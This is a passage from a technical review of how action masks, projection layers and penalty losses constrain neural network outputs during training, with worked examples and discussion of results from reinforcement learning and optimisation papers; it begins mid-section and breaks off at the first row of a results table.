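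Even so, the masked networks had learned something about which squares to choose. About three quarters of their orders on the largest map were invalid, whereas 99.7 percent of random choices would be. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen without any signal about the rule, and why invalid orders become more common on larger maps. Suppose all squares start with equal logits, and training raises the worker's logit and lowers the base's by the same amount until the masked agent picks the worker 99 percent of the time. Without the mask, the two valid squares together have 42 percent of the probability on the 4 × 4 map but less than 2 percent on the 24 × 24 map. Once the masked agent picks the worker 99 percent of the time, it has almost nothing left to gain, so the worker's logit stops rising long before it can outweigh the larger map's 574 invalid squares. The real networks did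 better, presumably because their weights are shared between squares and the layout of each map is fixed.

The mask in this experiment also covered only part of the rules. It restricted which unit could act and which could be attacked, but the agent could still tell the worker to harvest from a square with no mine. The agent learned about such mistakes by making them, and it retained what it had learned after the mask was removed.

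### Sampling with the mask and updating without it

Huang and Ontañón tested a variant called naive masking, which picks actions with the mask but computes the update from the unmasked probabilities. GrammarRL does the same for text. With the mask on, the naive agents reached returns of 59.6, 40, 40 and 38.5 from the smallest map to the largest. On the smallest map, they learned to cross to the other side for extra resources. But their policies changed much more between updates than with ordinary masking, and on the largest map they needed 49 percent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 percent for ordinary masking. Huang and Ontañón warn that this instability could hurt performance on harder tasks.

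Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the removal test on both kinds of agent, using the same game and maps, four seeds and twice as much training. Without the mask, the naive agents still had a return of about 30, while the ordinary masked agents barely worked on the smallest map and had a return of zero on the other three.

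That second result is much worse than Huang and Ontañón's returns of 26, 17 and 17 on those maps, and neither paper explains the difference. Such a difference would be expected if the raw probabilities of invalid actions are a side effect of masked training, since side effects can vary with details of the set-up. Hou and colleagues also had a stronger control, since their agents with a penalty of 0.01 had returns above 30 on both the smallest map and the 10 × 10 map. Compared with these agents, the masked network clearly depends on the mask on the 10 × 10 map.

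The naive update might help because, as in GrammarRL, it brings back the support loss, which pushes up the total probability of valid actions. This push is multiplied by the action's advantage, here meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that situation. Hou and colleagues interpret the extra term as a second objective that makes invalid actions less likely. But actions that do worse than average lower the total probability of valid actions, as with GrammarRL's candidates, and with exact advantages the two effects cancel on average.

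The likely explanation is proximal policy optimization (PPO), the training algorithm both teams used, which makes several updates from each batch of games. After the first update, the policy favours actions with positive advantages, so the average advantage under the new policy is above zero. The later updates therefore raise the total probability of valid actions. Errors in the estimated advantages may also contribute.

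Hou and colleagues' own off-policy method did best after the mask was removed, and the reason is easier to see here. PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and stops the update when the ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction. The off-policy method divides the action's new unmasked probability by its masked probability when the agent acted. If the valid actions together have only a tenth of the unmasked probability, every ratio starts at 0.1. That is already low enough to stop updates for bad actions, but PPO keeps raising the probability of good ones until the base network gives them about as much as the masked policy did. Much of that added probability comes from the invalid actions.

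### How unmasked training loses rare actions

The unmasked agents fail on the larger maps partly because they seldom find a useful order by chance. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify a second cause. Their main test is Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Craftax*. An action taken without its prerequisites has no effect but still uses up a turn. To go down a floor, the agent must stand on a staircase and have killed at least eight monsters on the current floor.

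Zabounidis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor that has a staircase at the far end. At first the agent chooses actions at random. In the corridor, moving right is useful and "descend" does nothing, so training raises the logit for moving right and lowers the logit for "descend". The same weights produce the logits at the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less likely there before the agent has ever reached it. By the time the agent arrives, it almost never tries "descend", the only action that would take it further.

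They prove a bound for a simplified network in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features, the numbers by which the network describes a situation. Let s\* be a state (a situation in the game) that the agent has not visited, and let a be an action that is valid there but invalid in every state visited so far. If all n actions start out equally likely, then after T training steps

probability of a at s\* ≤ e^(−K) / n

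where K is the total amount by which training has lowered the logit of a at s\*. The bound needs two conditions. In every visited state, the invalid action must be worse than the best valid one, and the features of s\* must overlap with those of the visited states, averaged with more weight on states where the action is likelier and more harmful.

Suppose the corridor has features (1, 0) and the staircase (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 0.8. Each training step that lowers the logit of "descend" by 0.1 in the corridor also lowers it by 0.08 at the staircase. After 50 such steps K is 4, and the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most e^(−4)/43, or about 0.0004, compared with 0.023 at the start. If the overlap were zero, training in the corridor would not affect the logit at the staircase.

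The formula does not quite support Zabounidis and colleagues' description of the decay as exponential in the number of training steps. Each step is proportional in size to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the steps shrink as the action becomes rarer. K then grows more and more slowly, and the decline can be far from exponential.

In Craftax, training without a mask suppressed "descend" even where it was valid. Its probability in those states fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million. With the mask, it remained between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agents recovered once they had reached staircases often enough to relearn the action's value. The lack of a mask mainly slowed learning, since after a billion frames the best unmasked network had a return of 43.9 and its masked counterpart 45.6.

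A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. The paper's first version uses this bonus to derive a lower limit on the suppressed probability. With the settings used for the best network and a maximum reward of 1, that limit is e^(−500,000), which is too small to offer any protection. In the conference version, Zabounidis and colleagues call the bonus reactive because it opposes the suppression only after the agent has reached the state.

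### What the mask does to the network's features

A mask prevents the suppression because the logit of "descend" no longer receives any gradient in corridors. It also removes a reason for the network to tell corridors from staircases. To measure this, Zabounidis and colleagues compared activations in the network's last shared layer between states where an action is valid and states where it is not. With masked training, the correlation between these activations stayed at about 0.8 or higher. It fell to about 0.4 when they added a classifier that had to predict which actions were valid from the same layer. Without a mask, it fell to about 0.3 for "descend".

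An unmasked agent gets more reward if it descends only at staircases, so training favors learning to tell staircases from other places. This is a simpler reading of the separation in the unmasked network than that of Zabounidis and colleagues, who call the separation an accident of the policy's collapse. In their experiment with an unmasked agent that also had a classifier, the probability of "descend" at staircases recovered just as the features separated.

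A correlation of 0.8 does not prove that the masked network does not represent where the staircases are. The features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are similar overall, but the second number alone distinguishes them. The raw probabilities in the paper's appendix are better evidence. Early in training, the masked network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid, more than ten times its starting value. Whenever the agent stood on a staircase, training raised the logit of "descend", and the shared weights probably carried the increase to all the states where the mask hid the action and nothing pushed the logit back down. This is the same mechanism as the suppression, but in the opposite direction.

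The effect was milder in a planning task. In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues (2026) trained agents to assign computing jobs from moving vehicles to roadside servers, which must have enough free processor, memory and disk capacity. One agent had a mask and the other was penalized for each impossible assignment, with everything else the same. The masked agent learned faster and ended with a return of about 280, compared with 240 to 250 for the penalized agent. The penalized agent's rate of impossible assignments peaked near 65 percent and fell to about 3 percent.

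Sayegh and colleagues then estimated how much each input contributed to the agents' decisions. Inputs that determine whether an assignment is possible, such as free capacity, accounted for 52 percent of the total in the masked agent and 60 percent in the penalised one. The gap is modest, with standard deviations of 6 and 3 points over five seeds, and an input can influence a decision without making it valid. The researchers did not report how often the masked agent chose impossible assignments without its mask. Still, the masked agent did not ignore these inputs. Capacity may also help predict which servers will be good choices later, so an agent can have a reason to track it even when a mask enforces the limit.

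### Craftax without the true mask

Zabounidis and colleagues also use the classifier to run an agent where no true mask is available. During training, the true mask is on and supplies the correct labels. Afterwards, the classifier replaces the mask and removes every action whose predicted chance of being valid is below one half. The table gives the returns on Craftax for three types of network: a plain one without memory, a recurrent one, and a larger hybrid that includes a transformer layer.

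| Network | Trained without a mask | Masked only, true mask | Masked only, true mask replaced | With classifier, true mask | With classifier, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The fall from 45.6 to −0.9 looks like the most extreme dependence in any of these experiments. Craftax takes its scoring from Crafter, an earlier game that Hafner (2021) presented in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. The player has at most nine health points and loses 0.1 from the return for each one lost, while every first achievement, such as collecting wood, adds at least 1. An agent that dies without achieving anything therefore gets −0.9. In Hafner's tests, an agent that chose actions at random averaged 2.1. The masked-only agents also scored −0.8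 or −0.9 on the close remake of Crafter, which is worse than random play.

The masked-only agents' results are reported under predicted masks, but these agents had no trained classifier to make predictions. The appendix attributes their collapse to this lack and does not specify what replaced the true mask. If an untrained classifier was used, it would have forbidden actions more or less arbitrarily, perhaps including the ones the agent needed to eat or move. The score would then reflect a bad mask and overstate the network's dependence on the true one.

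If there was no mask at all, the collapse is real. The raw probabilities make that believable, because an agent that assigns up to half its probability to "descend" in the wrong places, and probably treats other rare and valuable actions the same way, could waste nearly every turn until it starved. The drop was less extreme on a simpler game, where the agent walks through rooms and opens doors. There, the masked-only agents with recurrent and hybrid networks fell from 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.3. Switching the mask off and counting the invalid actions, as Huang and Ontañón did, would show which explanation is right. Until that is done, the −0.9 is weak evidence of how much these policies depend on their masks.

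The hybrid network's return falls from 48.8 with the true mask to 43.2 with the classifier, a loss of 11 percent. Zabounidis and colleagues report a loss of 2 percent because they compare 43.2 with the unmasked agent's 43.9. An agent trained without any mask eventually does equally well and needs no classifier, though it takes longer to find the stairs.

The classifier also makes a mistake about every two or three turns, because it judges 43 actions each turn with 99 percent accuracy. The harm from a mistake depends on the policy. Wrongly allowing an action that the policy would never choose does no harm, but wrongly allowing "descend" does a lot if the policy gives it a probability of 0.4. The classifier in the table therefore trains with a loss that gives more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour. When the classifier was trained with a standard loss, which weights all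 actions equally, the hybrid network reached only 21.2 with predicted masks.

This replaces one mask with another, so the policy still chooses among actions that something else has approved. Its good score is little evidence of whether it would choose valid actions without a mask, and Zabounidis and colleagues give no return for it with both masks switched off. Their appendix does report that the classifier lowers the raw probability of "descend" in states where that action is invalid, so some of what the classifier learns seems to reach the policy through the shared layers.

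## Projection layers that move an output into the allowed set

Masks suit outputs that come from a fixed list, such as tokens or moves in a game. Many networks output continuous numbers, such as how much power each generator on a grid should produce, and the usual constraint layer for these is a projection. In the energy form, the projection left the network with no gradient on the sum of the two boxes. The same result can be shown for any requirement made of linear equations with a few lines of algebra.

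### Why the violation gets no gradient

Let y be the raw output, a column of numbers. A set of linear equations has the form Ay = b, where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one equation and b holds the required values. For two outputs that must sum to 1, A is (1, 1) and b is 1. We assume that none of the equations is redundant.

The projection looks for the point z that satisfies Az = b and is closest to y. The shortest path to the allowed set meets it at right angles, and the directions at right angles to it are combinations of the rows of A. So z = y − Aᵀλ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped and λ holds one unknown number per equation. Putting this into Az = b gives AAᵀλ = Ay − b, and therefore

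z = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b)

The last bracket is the violation, the amount by which the raw output misses each equation. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) describes a constraint layer that reduces to this formula when the lower and upper limits on each quantity are equal.

The Jacobian of the layer is the table of slopes of every final number with respect to every raw number. Here it is

P = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

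where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column of numbers unchanged. Multiplying P by A gives A − AAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A, which is zero. If g is the gradient of the loss at the final output, backpropagation delivers Pg to the raw output. A step of size η against that gradient changes Ay by −ηAPg, which is also zero. The gradient can move the raw output along the allowed set but never towards it or away from it, whatever the loss.

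Suppose the two outputs must sum to 1 and the correct answer is (0.7, 0.3). A raw output of (5.7, 5.3) sums to 11, so the projection subtracts 5 from each number to give (0.7, 0.3). The loss is zero and training stops, although the raw sum is off by 10.

Ordinary training would have noticed the error. When the correct answer t lies in the allowed set, Pythagoras's theorem splits the ordinary squared error into two parts:

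‖y − t‖² = ‖z − t‖² + ‖y − z‖²

The first term is the loss after projection, and the second is the squared size of the correction. In this example the split is 50 = 0 + 50, and for the energy form with a raw pair of 70 and 40 it is 100 = 50 + 50. This corresponds to Kim's identity for masks, in which the cross-entropy is the masked loss plus the support loss. In both cases, training through the layer drops the second term, which is the only one that depends on the violation.

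### From the raw output to the weights

Training changes the raw output only by adjusting weights. The last layer of most networks computes y = Wh + c, where h is the previous layer's output, W is a matrix of weights and c is a list of biases. A gradient step changes W by −ηPghᵀ and c by −ηPg. Multiplying either change by A gives zero again, so AW and Ac keep the values they had before training.

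If only the last layer is trainable, Ay therefore keeps its initial value for every input, including inputs outside the training set. Averaging over a batch doesn't change this, because a step along any one example's gradient leaves Ay unchanged. The required values b may vary between inputs, but A must be the same for all of them. Suppose one input's constraint fixes y₁ + y₂ and another's fixes 2y₁ + y₂. A step that raises y₁ by 1 and lowers y₂ by 1 preserves the first quantity but raises the second by 1.

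The result also assumes plain gradient descent. The optimizer Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. With three outputs that must add to a fixed total, the biases might have a gradient of (2, −1, −1), which adds to zero. Adam's first step is about the same size for all three, so it lowers the first bias and raises the other two by equal amounts, which raises the sum. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls Ay towards zero, and this reduces the violation only if zero is closer to the required value.

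Changes in the hidden layers can increase or reduce the violation. In the energy form, raw outputs of 70 and 40 give a gradient of (10, −10). If both outputs depend on a single hidden number h, with weights of 2 and 1, the gradient for h is 2 × 10 − 1 × 10 = 10. A step of size 0.01 lowers h by 0.1, so the outputs fall by 0.2 and 0.1 and their sum drops from 110 to 109.7. If the weights are 1 and 2 instead, the gradient for h is −10, h rises by 0.1, and the sum grows to 110.3. The projected answer improves by the same amount in both cases.

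In general, a step in h changes Ay by −ηAWWᵀPg. In a wide network with independent random weights, WWᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so this change is close to zero. The violation should then drift slowly at first, with nothing steering the output towards the requirement.

### Limits, corners and clipped outputs

Many requirements set a limit instead of an exact value. When the raw output is within the limit, the layer leaves it unchanged and passes the full gradient back. If the raw output exceeds the limit, the layer moves it to the limit and blocks the gradient in the direction that crosses the limit.

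Losing part of the gradient can do more harm when the constraint is a limit than when it is an equation. If an equation fixes the sum of the outputs, all allowed answers have the same sum, so the gradient on the sum carries no information about which of them is correct. With a limit, the correct answer may lie well inside the allowed set. Suppose a percentage may not exceed 100, the correct value is 90 and the network proposes 130. The layer outputs 100, as it would for 129 or 131, so the gradient is zero and the network stays stuck with a wrong answer.

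Each additional independent limit that the raw output breaks can remove another direction from the gradient. At a corner of the allowed set, the broken limits together cover every direction, so no gradient reaches the network. Clipping, which restricts each number separately to its permitted range, has the same effect on each output individually.

Finding the nearest point under several limits generally requires solving an optimization problem for every example. HardNet avoids this with a formula that moves each quantity that breaks its limit back to that limit and leaves the other constrained quantities unchanged. The result lies in the allowed set but is not always the nearest point. The formula needs at least as many outputs as independent constraints.

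Min and Azizan show that gradients can vanish in their layer too. Their small network has two outputs, and the second may not exceed 0.9. On a single example with a correct answer of (−0.5, 0.5), the network started above the limit, and training with a small step size stalled there because, once the first output was correct, the only remaining error was in the clipped output, which had no gradient. Either adding a second example or making the step size ten times larger got the network below the limit. The network initially exceeded the limit on both examples, so the clipped output had no gradient on either. Its first movement must have come from training on errors in the first output, which changed hidden units that also feed the second.

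Min and Azizan conclude that such stalls are rare in practice, because other examples in a batch usually supply a useful gradient. In *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) found that they were not rare in one reinforcement learning task. Their agent distributed 150 bikes among five stations with room for 35 bikes each. It learned with DDPG, an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return of each action, and uses the critic's gradient to move the policy towards better actions. A projection at the end of the policy kept each allocation within these limits.

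The agent made almost no progress. Lin and colleagues measured the gradient on both sides of the projection and found that it was never zero at the final action but mostly close to zero at the raw action. Corners of the allowed set are a plausible reason. If four stations are full, the fifth must have ten bikes, and small changes to a raw action that projects to this allocation have no effect. A batch does not help much if most of its examples also project to corners, which is likely early in training, when raw actions tend to be far from the allowed set.

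Raw violations can become more common during training. This happened when the same kind of agent was trained to assign traffic to the links of a communication network. The agent first proposed low rates, which mostly stayed within the links' capacity. It then raised the rates to get a higher return, and its raw actions exceeded the limits more often.

### Sending the gradient around the layer

One way to avoid a blocked gradient is to use a straight-through gradient. The forward pass still projects the output, but backpropagation treats the layer as if it had changed nothing, in effect replacing P with the identity matrix I.

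A straight-through gradient reduces a violation only when the final output is also wrong. In the example with the limit of 100, the raw output is 130 and the final output is 100. If the correct value is 90, the final output is 10 too high, so the gradient lowers the raw output until it reaches 90, which is within the limit. But if the correct value is 100, the loss is zero from the start and the raw output stays at 130.

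When the constraints are linear equations and the loss is squared error, the straight-through gradient equals the exact gradient through the projection. The projected output and the correct answer both satisfy the equations, so the loss gradient, which is proportional to their difference, already has no component perpendicular to the allowed set.

With other losses, the straight-through gradient can make the violation grow. Suppose two generators must supply one unit of power together, at costs of 2 and 1 per unit, and training minimizes the total cost. The cost gradient is (2, 1). Backpropagating through the projection changes it to (0.5, −0.5), which shifts production to the cheaper generator and preserves the sum. The straight-through gradient instead lowers both raw outputs, the expensive generator's twice as much. The final split improves at the same rate because the projection restores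 the total, but the raw sum falls further at every step.

Lin and colleagues use a different method to avoid passing gradients through the projection. The method first projects the raw action onto the allowed set. It then uses the critic's gradient at the projected action to find the most promising action in the set, and moves a small part of the way towards it. The resulting reference action is also in the allowed set if the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Training then moves the raw action towards the reference action by minimizing the squared error between them.

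The difference between the raw action and the reference action is the projection's correction plus a small step that improves the return. The update therefore restores the correction term that training through a projection leaves out. It was meant to fix zero gradients, but it also trains the policy to propose allowed actions.

The results fit this account. In one test, a simulated running robot had a limit on the total power of its six joints. Before projection, the new method's actions broke the limit on 3 percent of steps, compared with more than 75 percent for three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) that also had their actions projected. The new method's return was 6,513. SAC, the best of the three, reached 4,874, and the agent that trained through the projection reached 1,399.

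The 3 percent figure is direct evidence about the raw output, but it comes from training with the projection on, which determined the situations the robot encountered. There was also no control trained without the limit. The result does show that two policies trained behind the same projection can differ greatly in how often their outputs need correcting, depending on the update.

### Penalizing the distance moved

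A more direct remedy is to charge the network for the size of the correction. Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, do this for networks that solve optimization problems, such as setting generators to meet demand at the lowest cost. Their constraint layer starts from the raw output and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the total squared violation, until almost none is left. For linear equations, this procedure ends at the same point as a projection, so by itself it would also leave the violation without a gradient. The training loss is

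f(z) + (ρ/2)‖y − z‖²

where f is the objective of the problem, such as the cost, z is the corrected output, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty.

With linear equations, the objective moves the raw output parallel to the allowed set, and the penalty moves it straight towards the set. At the raw output of (5.7, 5.3), the penalty has a gradient of ρ × (5, 5). If ρ times the step size is 0.1, the excess in the sum falls by a tenth at each step, from 10 to 9 and then to 8.1. Because the two directions are perpendicular, the penalty need not make the final answer worse, although a network of limited size may still have to balance the two terms in its weights.

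When the objective is a squared error against known answers, setting ρ = 2 makes the loss equal to the ordinary squared error, by the identity above. Training through the projection with this penalty is then identical to training without the projection.

A penalty on distance is less effective at moving a clipped output back inside the limit. In the example with the limit of 100, the penalty lowers the raw output from 130 towards 100, but its gradient fades as the output gets close. The objective still provides no gradient while the raw output is above the limit. In this simple case, the violation shrinks to almost zero, but the final answer stays at 100 instead of 90. The method of Lin and colleagues avoids this problem because its reference action can lie inside the limit.

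Nguyen and Donti include the penalty partly to draw raw outputs closer to the allowed set and partly because their proof that training converges relies on it. They report corrected outputs within 0.2 percent of the optimum on convex problems. Measuring how far the penalty moved the raw outputs would require comparing their violation rates with and without it.

A warm start addresses the same problem. Min and Azizan suggest training without the layer at first and penalizing violations instead, so that most raw outputs are already in the allowed set when the layer is turned on. They used a warm start of 100 epochs (passes through the training data) in their experiment on optimization problems, but did not compare results with and without the warm start.

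If training after the warm start gives no gradient on the violation, the network tends to keep whatever it learned in the first 100 epochs, before the layer was turned on. It might then pass a removal test only because of those epochs. Separating the effect of the warm start from that of later training would require measuring the raw violations when the layer is turned on and again at the end.

### Adding the layer after training

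The most common experiment with projections is the late-addition test. Grontas and colleagues ran it for Πnet on problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 limits. They trained one network through the projection and another with a penalty for violations instead, adding the projection to the second only at evaluation. They measured relative suboptimality, which is how much worse the network's answer is than a conventional solver's, as a fraction of the solver's value.

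After about 8 seconds of training, the network trained through the projection had a relative suboptimality of 0.0022, and the network trained without it had 0.0218. With 50 seconds of training, the first improved to 0.0007, while the second did not improve with more training or more tuning. Both satisfied the constraints equally well because both used the projection at evaluation.

Grontas and colleagues explain the gap with a small example. The output may not exceed the input x, and the objective is lowest at x + 2, with the best allowed answer at x − 2. A network trained without the constraint learns x + 2, which the projection moves to x, an allowed answer but not the best one. Training through the projection can find x − 2, but if the raw outputs all start above x, the zero-gradient problem applies again and the network also ends up at x. Some problems have no solution without their constraints.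 If the objective rewards larger outputs, for example, an unconstrained network's outputs grow forever, so there is no sensible output to project.

The risk is smaller when the training data contains the correct answers. Min and Azizan prove that projecting onto a convex set never moves an output further from a target inside the set. Adding a projection late therefore cannot increase the total squared error, though it can make an individual number worse, as it did in the energy form. This guarantee does not hold when the network is trained on an objective such as cost.

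*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021), an earlier system for the same kind of problem, trains a network to output some of the variables and computes the rest from the equations. It then takes five or ten small correction steps to reduce any violations of the limits. The training loss contains the objective and a penalty for violations that remain after the correction. The developers also tested the system with one part removed at a time, which allows a closer look at what each part does.

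The table shows results on a convex problem, a non-convex variant and a 57-node power grid. Each cell gives the objective (lower is better) and then the largest violation of a limit in the final output, averaged over the test problems.

| Variant | Convex problem | Non-convex problem | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −15.05; 0.00 | −11.59; 0.00 | 3.81; 0.00 |
| Complete DC3 | −13.46; 0.00 | −10.66; 0.00 | 3.82; 0.00 |
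| Correction only at evaluation | −1.39; 0.02 | −0.29; 0.01 | 3.82; 0.00 |
| No correction at all | −1.23; 0.09 | −0.27; 0.03 | 3.82; 0.01 |
| No penalty for violations | −21.84; 23.83 | −13.81; 15.21 | 3.11; 2.33 |

The second and third rows show the effect of adding the correction only at evaluation. This loses nearly all of the objective's value on the first two problems but none on the power grid, perhaps because the limits there are easier to satisfy, as Donti and colleagues suggest.

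The large gaps probably exaggerate the benefit of training through the correction. A plain network with only the penalty, and neither the correction nor the equations built in, still reached a good objective value of −12.57 on the convex problem, although it did not satisfy the equations exactly. The variant trained without the correction also had widely varying results, with a standard deviation of 0.97 over five runs, so this combination of parts seems to have made training unreliable.

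The network in the last row was trained through the correction the whole time, yet its outputs still broke the limits by a wide margin after correction. Its objective of −21.84 is better than the solver's −15.05 only because its outputs broke the limits. The correction's ten small steps do not guarantee an allowed output, so the network could lower its loss by producing raw outputs too far out for the correction to bring back. An exact projection does not create this incentive, because the final output is allowed wherever the raw one lies.

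Even in the complete DC3, training does little to push raw outputs into the allowed set, because the penalty applies after the correction. The penalty is zero for any raw output that the correction can fully repair, so the network only has to produce outputs that are repairable.

None of these variants tests a network that was trained with the correction and then evaluated without it. The one variant evaluated without correction was also trained without it, so its small violation of 0.09 measures what the network learned from the penalty.

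The late-addition results for Πnet show that the base network adapts to the projection, since it learns to propose points that become good solutions once projected. But these results also don't show how close the raw outputs are to correct. The projection moves many different raw outputs to the same point, so the improvement would be tenfold whether the raw outputs were almost correct or, like (5.7, 5.3), far away.

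The algebra gives a reason to expect large violations before the projection. In the Πnet experiment, the matrix A is the same for every problem and only the required values change. The loss has no penalty term, so it doesn't directly train the last layer to match those values. Without the projection, the network could satisfy the equations only through side effects of training, which seem unlikely to match a different set of 50 values in each problem.

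However, this need not count as dependence when the comparison is with a network trained on the objective alone. Min and Azizan trained such a control on similar problems, with no correct answers to learn from. It violated all 50 equations and, on average, 12 of the 50 limits, and its objective was −27.43, compared with the solver's −14.28. The objective itself drew the outputs away from the allowed set. Their penalized network is a much stronger control because it satisfied the limits and its largest error on any equation averaged 0.4.

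Min and Azizan prove that if a network can approximate any function, then the same network with their layer added can approximate any function that obeys the constraints. The proof starts from weights for which the raw output is already close to the correct answer. So weights that would pass a removal test exist, but nothing in training through the layer favors them over weights that produce the same final outputs from raw outputs far outside the allowed set.

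### Projecting the weight updates

The projection can also act on the training step. Márquez-Neila and colleagues did this for a network that estimates the positions of 17 human joints from a photograph. They set six conditions requiring symmetry between the left and right sides of the body. For example, the two forearms should have the same length, and so should the two calves.

At each step, the method approximates the conditions on a small batch of images as linear equations in the weights. It then solves for the change in weights that reduces the prediction error and, according to the approximation, brings the violations to zero. The network therefore learns from its violations, a training signal that projecting the output removes. No projection layer remains after training, so every evaluation measures the base network alone.

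In experiments by Márquez-Neila and colleagues, the best model used a penalty and Adam, with the best hard-constrained model close behind. They had expected a hard constraint to work better than a penalty, since it needs no hand-tuned weight and aims for exact satisfaction. But the hard-constrained networks did not satisfy the conditions exactly even on the training images, and training them was on average between 10 and 100 times slower.

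They attribute the failure to working with a few images at a time. The network has millions of weights and the data set more than 160,000 images, so enforcing all the conditions at once would take far too much computation. Each step satisfies the conditions for one batch and can break them for earlier batches. The linear equations from different images can also be nearly parallel but slightly incompatible, and their exact solution then lies far from the current weights.

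To check this explanation, they built an artificial problem with a million variables and 200 conditions that almost agree, and enforced a random batch of 20 at each step. The hard method behaved erratically and often increased violations of the conditions it was enforcing, while a penalty reduced violations smoothly. A penalty requires only a small improvement on each batch, so conflicts between batches do much less damage.

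## Losses that penalise violations and leave the output free

A penalty for violations acts during training and does not directly modify the network's output. There is no constraint layer to remove, so every evaluation already measures the base network alone. Penalties belong in the comparison because they supply a training signal that masks and projections do not. On the larger µRTS maps, penalised agents learned to follow the rules but learned little else. When the rule applies to a structured output, a network can also become much better at obeying it than at finding the right answer.

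### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define a penalty for any requirement that a logical formula can express. The network gives a probability to each of several yes/no variables. Imagine drawing every variable at random, independently, with its own probability. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the draw satisfies the formula:

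L = −log Σ (∏ pᵢ × ∏ (1 − pⱼ))

The sum runs over all satisfying assignments. In each assignment, i indexes the true variables and j indexes the false ones. The support loss of a language model is the case where each satisfying assignment is one allowed token.

Suppose the formula is "exactly one of three is true" and the network's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Satisfying assignment | Probability |
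|---|---|
| Only the first is true | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| Only the second is true | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| Only the third is true | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

These add up to 0.488, so the semantic loss is −log 0.488 = 0.717. Its slopes with respect to the three probabilities are −0.37, 0.49 and 0.53, so a training step raises the first probability and lowers the other two.

Among the draws that satisfy the formula, the first variable is true in 0.336/0.488 = 69 percent, the second in 20 percent and the third in 11 percent. The slope with respect to each logit is the variable's current probability minus this share, which gives −0.09, 0.10 and 0.09. Training therefore moves each probability towards the variable's share among the satisfying draws.

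This calculation does not use the correct answer. If the third variable is the true one, the semantic loss still lowers its predicted probability, and only the ordinary loss can raise it. Xu and colleagues therefore add the semantic loss, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary loss.

Listing every assignment soon becomes infeasible, since 24 variables already have almost 17 million possible assignments. Xu and colleagues instead convert the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses partial results. Computing the loss and its gradient then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, although building the circuit is itself very hard for some formulas.

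The semantic loss needs no correct answers, so it can also train a network on unlabelled examples. With labels for only 100 handwritten digits, adding unlabelled images and the "exactly one class" formula raised accuracy from 78 to 98 percent. Penalising uncertainty instead, without a formula, raised it to 96 percent, so most of the gain probably came from making the network more confident. With labels for every image, the semantic loss made no difference, because a network that fits valid labels almost perfectly already satisfies the formula.

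### Valid paths and valid rankings

Xu and colleagues also chose two tasks in which ordinary training does not teach the requirement. In one, the network receives a 4 × 4 grid with some edges missing and has to mark the edges on the shortest path between two points. The formula requires the marked edges to form a path between those points. In the other, the network receives a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and has to predict how that person ranks four more. Its output has 16 variables of the form "this item is in that position", and only 24 of the 65,536 possible assignments are valid rankings. The control is the same network trained on the same data without the semantic loss.

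The share of valid paths rose from 7 to 70 percent, and the share of valid rankings from 3 to 55 percent. The share of completely correct outputs also rose, from 5.6 to 28.5 percent for paths and from 1.0 to 13.6 percent for rankings. But accuracy on the individual yes/no variables fell from 86 to 83 percent for paths and from 76 to 72 percent for rankings.

Only the first pair of figures measures validity by itself. A completely correct output must be both valid and accurate, and the score on individual variables ignores validity. Most of the newly valid outputs were incorrect, and the share of all outputs that were valid but incorrect rose from less than 2 percent to more than 41 percent in both tasks.

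The control rarely produced a valid output even though every training answer was valid, probably because the network predicts each variable separately. Suppose exactly one of three variables is true, and their probabilities given the evidence are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. These are the best probabilities the network can give under the ordinary loss, but they all round to "false", so the output is never valid. It still gets two of the three variables right each time. A network that always marks only the first variable true is always valid and is completely correct 40 percent of the time, but it averages only 60 percent on the individual variables. The results for paths and rankings show the same pattern.

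### Comparison with a layer that guarantees validity

A hard constraint can use the same formula. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer that masks every assignment that violates the formula, much as Papay and colleagues masked invalid label sequences. If the variables are independent, the total that the layer divides by to normalise its output is the probability whose negative logarithm is the semantic loss.

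Ahmed and colleagues repeated the path and ranking tasks and added a third, in which the network must find the route with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft II. One method they compared combines the semantic loss with an entropy term, which makes the network's predictions more confident. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of valid outputs, completely correct outputs and correct individual variables, in that order.

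| Method | Paths | Rankings | Warcraft routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0; 5.6; 85.9 | 2.7; 1.0; 75.8 | 56.9; 55.0; 97.7 |
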